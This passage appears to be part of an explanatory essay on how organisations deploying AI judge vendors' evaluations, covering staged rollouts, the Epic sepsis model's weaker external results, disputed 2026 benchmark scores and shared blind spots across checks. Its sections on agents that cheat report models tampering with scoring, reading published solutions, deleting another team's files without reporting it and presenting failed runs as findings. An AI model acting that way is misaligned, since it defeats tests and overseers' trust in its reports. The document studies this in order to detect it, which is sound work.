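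- Waiting a day costs $1,000, as much as it could possibly save.
- Waiting 28 days costs $28,000.

A short canary is worth the delay here, but a long bake time isn't. If attackers are already using the weakness and the daily chance of theft rises to 5 percent, even an hour's delay has an expected cost of about $2,100, so the shop should install the fix immediately.

The shop should therefore give security fixes an hour's canary and changes in behaviour the full staged rollout. Vendors often ship both in one update, and a new model may resist manipulation better but judge refunds worse. In that case, the shop can disable the refund tool, install the update immediately and have clerks pay refunds until the tests are complete.

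## Relying on the vendor's evaluation: sepsis alerts and AI agents

A deployer that, unlike CrowdStrike's customers, can hold back a vendor's update still needs evidence to decide whether to accept it. The easiest evidence to get is the vendor's own test results. Many US hospitals adopted a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without testing it on their own patients. At one large hospital, it performed far worse than the vendor had reported.

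### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells the software that many US hospitals use to keep patient records. Its sepsis model uses those records to recalculate each inpatient's risk every 15 minutes. The first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital for facts such as age and vital signs. Epic had developed it using data from about 405,000 patient stays in three health systems.

Epic reported that the model's *AUC* was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

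In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They studied 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The table shows the results for an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
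| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false. The 843 correct alerts overstate its value, because all but 183 of those patients received antibiotics in time anyway.

Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. But lowering the alert threshold would have caught more cases only by raising more false alarms, and it could not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

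### Why Epic's figure was higher

Much of the gap probably comes from timing. The Michigan team's main result used only scores from before sepsis began. Adding scores from the first three hours after onset raised the AUC to 0.80, well inside Epic's range. By then doctors had often ordered tests or antibiotics, and the model could read those orders in the record. An alert then mostly repeats what the doctor already suspects. A 2024 study from the same university excluded every score from after doctors had begun to act on suspected sepsis, and the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version.

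The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic used the diagnosis codes on hospital bills, while the Michigan team combined codes with clinical signs. Billing codes depend on what doctors recognised and wrote down, so they can leave out cases in which a warning would have helped.

The review *Transforming sepsis management* points out that the mix of patients also affects how many alerts are correct. In Michigan, where 7 percent of stays involved sepsis, 12 percent of alerts were correct. On a ward where 2 percent of patients develop sepsis, fewer than 4 percent of the same model's alerts would be correct, even if it recognised the disease equally well.

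Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version trains on each hospital's data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. That looks like a large improvement, although studies that define sepsis differently aren't strictly comparable. The results still varied a lot between hospitals, and most alerts were false. The study advises every hospital to test the model locally.

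### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

Buyers of AI agents usually see scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a small fraction of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The research group Epoch AI got a very different result that month when it tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

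The scores come from grading by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of the same test, in which a score was the share of an employee's requirements that the output met. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output in that round. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

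GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessors of November's two models, both scored 65 percent in October. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's upgrade raised its score on Epoch's work by 17 points, while OpenAI's produced no gain. A deployer with similar work that upgraded from GPT-6 Astra because of its successor's benchmark scores would have been disappointed.

The 17-point gap is imprecise, however. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If November's had about as many, and the gap between the models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the true average gap could be anywhere from 2 to 32 points. Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the test leaves out some of the work that AI already does well.

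A different model can come first when another group chooses the tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it poor at software engineering. A shop shouldn't choose its refund agent based on either average score.

The software around a model can matter more than the tasks. The foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark recorded 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter for the provider. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score, according to EconoTimes (2026). Both scores are correct, but they describe different versions of the agent, and using the shop's own software would create a third version.

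### Agents that cheat

A benchmark score can also be wrong because the agent cheated. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that tests 20 models on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

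Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and didn't report it.

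The spread between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too wide to be noise, so the comparison is useful for ruling models out. But the shop can't use it to predict how often a refund agent would cheat. A model that averages 0.8 percent could cheat in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, and the shop's work might resemble that one scenario. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops vendors from training on them but also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

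Cheating is also hard to count. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case its software found in old test records, but warns that the software may have missed others.

Cheating can greatly inflate published scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skill, and audited every run. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Without those passes, the success rate was 26.1 percent. Anthropic had reported a pass rate near 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on this benchmark without an audit for cheating. Strict instructions reduced cheating overall but didn't end it, and four models cheated more often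 under them.

### One error in three safeguards

A wrong score does the most damage when a deployer uses it for more than one decision. For example, the refund agent's vendor might supply a scoring tool that counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves satisfied. The shop might approve any version that resolves at least 85 percent of test conversations. It might then use the same tool to compare the canary with the old version, and roll back if the resolution rate falls below 80 percent.

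| Per 1,000 conversations | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly resolved | 840 | 820 |
| Undeserved refund, customer satisfied | 10 | 80 |
| Vendor's resolution rate | 85% | 90% |

The new version passes the approval gate and beats the old one in the canary. The rollback will never start, because undeserved refunds push the score further above the level that would trigger it. A single mistake about what counts as "resolved" therefore disables all three safeguards, even though they look separate. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-4o, which it trained and tested on users' approval.

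To see how much this costs in general, take three checks that each miss 20 percent of faulty versions. If their errors are independent, all three miss a fault with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.8 percent. Now let all three use the vendor's score, and let $b$ be the share of faults that the score can't reveal. If each check misses any other fault with probability $m$, all three fail with probability

$$b+(1-b)\,m^3$$

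If $b$ is 10 percent, $m$ has to be about 11 percent for each check to still miss 20 percent overall. The three checks together then miss 10.1 percent.

| Checks | Faulty versions that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 8 |
| Three that use the vendor's score | 101 |
| Two that use the vendor's score and one independent check | 22 |
| The same, but the independent check catches only half of all faults | 56 |

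Further checks based on the vendor's score would barely help, since 100 of the 101 are faults the score can't reveal. Replacing one of the three checks with the shop's own would help a great deal, even if it is much worse than the vendor's. For example, checking refunds against the carrier's delivery records would show 80 undeserved refunds per 1,000 conversations instead of 10.

### The case for relying on the vendor

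Most deployers can't repeat a vendor's tests. To have a good chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in 100,000, the shop would need 300,000 conversations, or 300 days of all its traffic. A large vendor can run that many tests in far less time. It can also examine the model's training and internal reasoning, and it employs people who know how to test whether a model will deceive people or help with weapons. It is better for the vendor to do this work than for a thousand shops to attempt it separately.

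Some vendors also have outsiders test their models. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these groups examined areas including deception and hacking. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that no single team can explore every useful kind of test, which supports combining the vendor's evidence with evidence from other sources.

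These are good reasons to accept the vendor's results on questions that have the same answer for every customer, such as whether a model helps someone make a weapon. The vendor's scale matters little for testing whether the model pays the right refunds, because that depends on the shop's returns policy. Epic's development data covered ten times as many stays as the Michigan test, but Epic could not have learned from it how the model would perform on Michigan's patients.

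### A test set of the deployer's own

A local test can be much smaller than the Michigan study. That hospital had about 120 stays a day, so it would have had 1,000 within nine days, including about 66 with sepsis. A model that catches 80 percent of cases would have flagged about 53 of the 66, and Epic's would have flagged about 22, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. The hospital could have collected this evidence in a shadow run, with the alerts hidden from doctors. Reviewing the records to decide which patients had sepsis would have been the slow part. At ten minutes a record, it would have taken about 170 hours, though staff could have reduced that by reading all the flagged records and only a sample of the rest.

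Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, similarly suggested testing AI on office tasks that people do regularly and repeating the tests as models improve. The shop could start with 300 past conversations, including 100 about parcels that customers said were late. It should take the correct outcomes from delivery and payment records, because an AI judge from the same vendor might share the agent's errors. It should also keep the test cases private and add new ones every month.

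The shop can test for cheating with Efroni's method, which plants shortcuts whose use software can detect. A test order might include a manager's override code that the agent has no permission to use. If the agent enters the code, the payment software records it, so nobody has to interpret the conversation. NIST also advises evaluators to actively look for cheating.

The shop's test set mostly contains problems the shop has already had, so it will miss some faults too. The vendor's tests are unlikely to miss the same ones, so these gaps matter less than they seem to.

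### Assessors inside the laboratories

Outside assessors can examine things customers never see. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR is also one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can ask it to delay publication.

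METR's earlier review of Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research gives an idea of what such access adds (METR, 2026). According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's staff read five passages missing from the public report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, so readers can at least see which ones they have to take on trust.

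Delays are a bigger problem for deployers than redactions. If an assessor finds that a model misreports its actions, a deployer can act on that finding without the confidential details, but a finding that arrives two months after the deployer adopted the model is too late to inform that decision. Labs could help by publishing a list of pending reports on each new model, so that deployers know to wait.

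Assessors also have little reason to study refunds. Their work covers areas such as alignment and the laboratory's safeguards, so a model could pass all their tests and still misread a returns policy. A deployer can rely on their findings instead of trusting the vendor on those general questions, but it still needs its own test set.

### What regulators ask of the buyer

Bank supervisors have dealt with models bought from vendors for longer than most. US supervisors wrote in 2011 that banks should validate vendors' products, even when the vendor keeps the inner workings secret, and should plan for the vendor withdrawing a model. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for managing model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital. These banks must check that a vendor's model has passed validation to their own standards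 and that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and must then monitor the model against their own outcomes. A similar rule for hospitals would have barred them from relying on Epic's AUC alone.

The EU AI Act requires less of most deployers before they start. Deployers of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. They must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, suspend it and inform the provider. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that evaluate people's credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. These duties have the same uncertain start date as the stop-button requirement.

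The Act doesn't generally require deployers to repeat the provider's accuracy tests, which is reasonable for small organisations. But it does require them to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If those instructions recommend the provider's own score, a deployer that follows them carefully could build the shared blind spot into its monitoring. Even if these rules don't apply to it, the shop could adopt the British banks' standard and judge the agent by the shop's own refund records.
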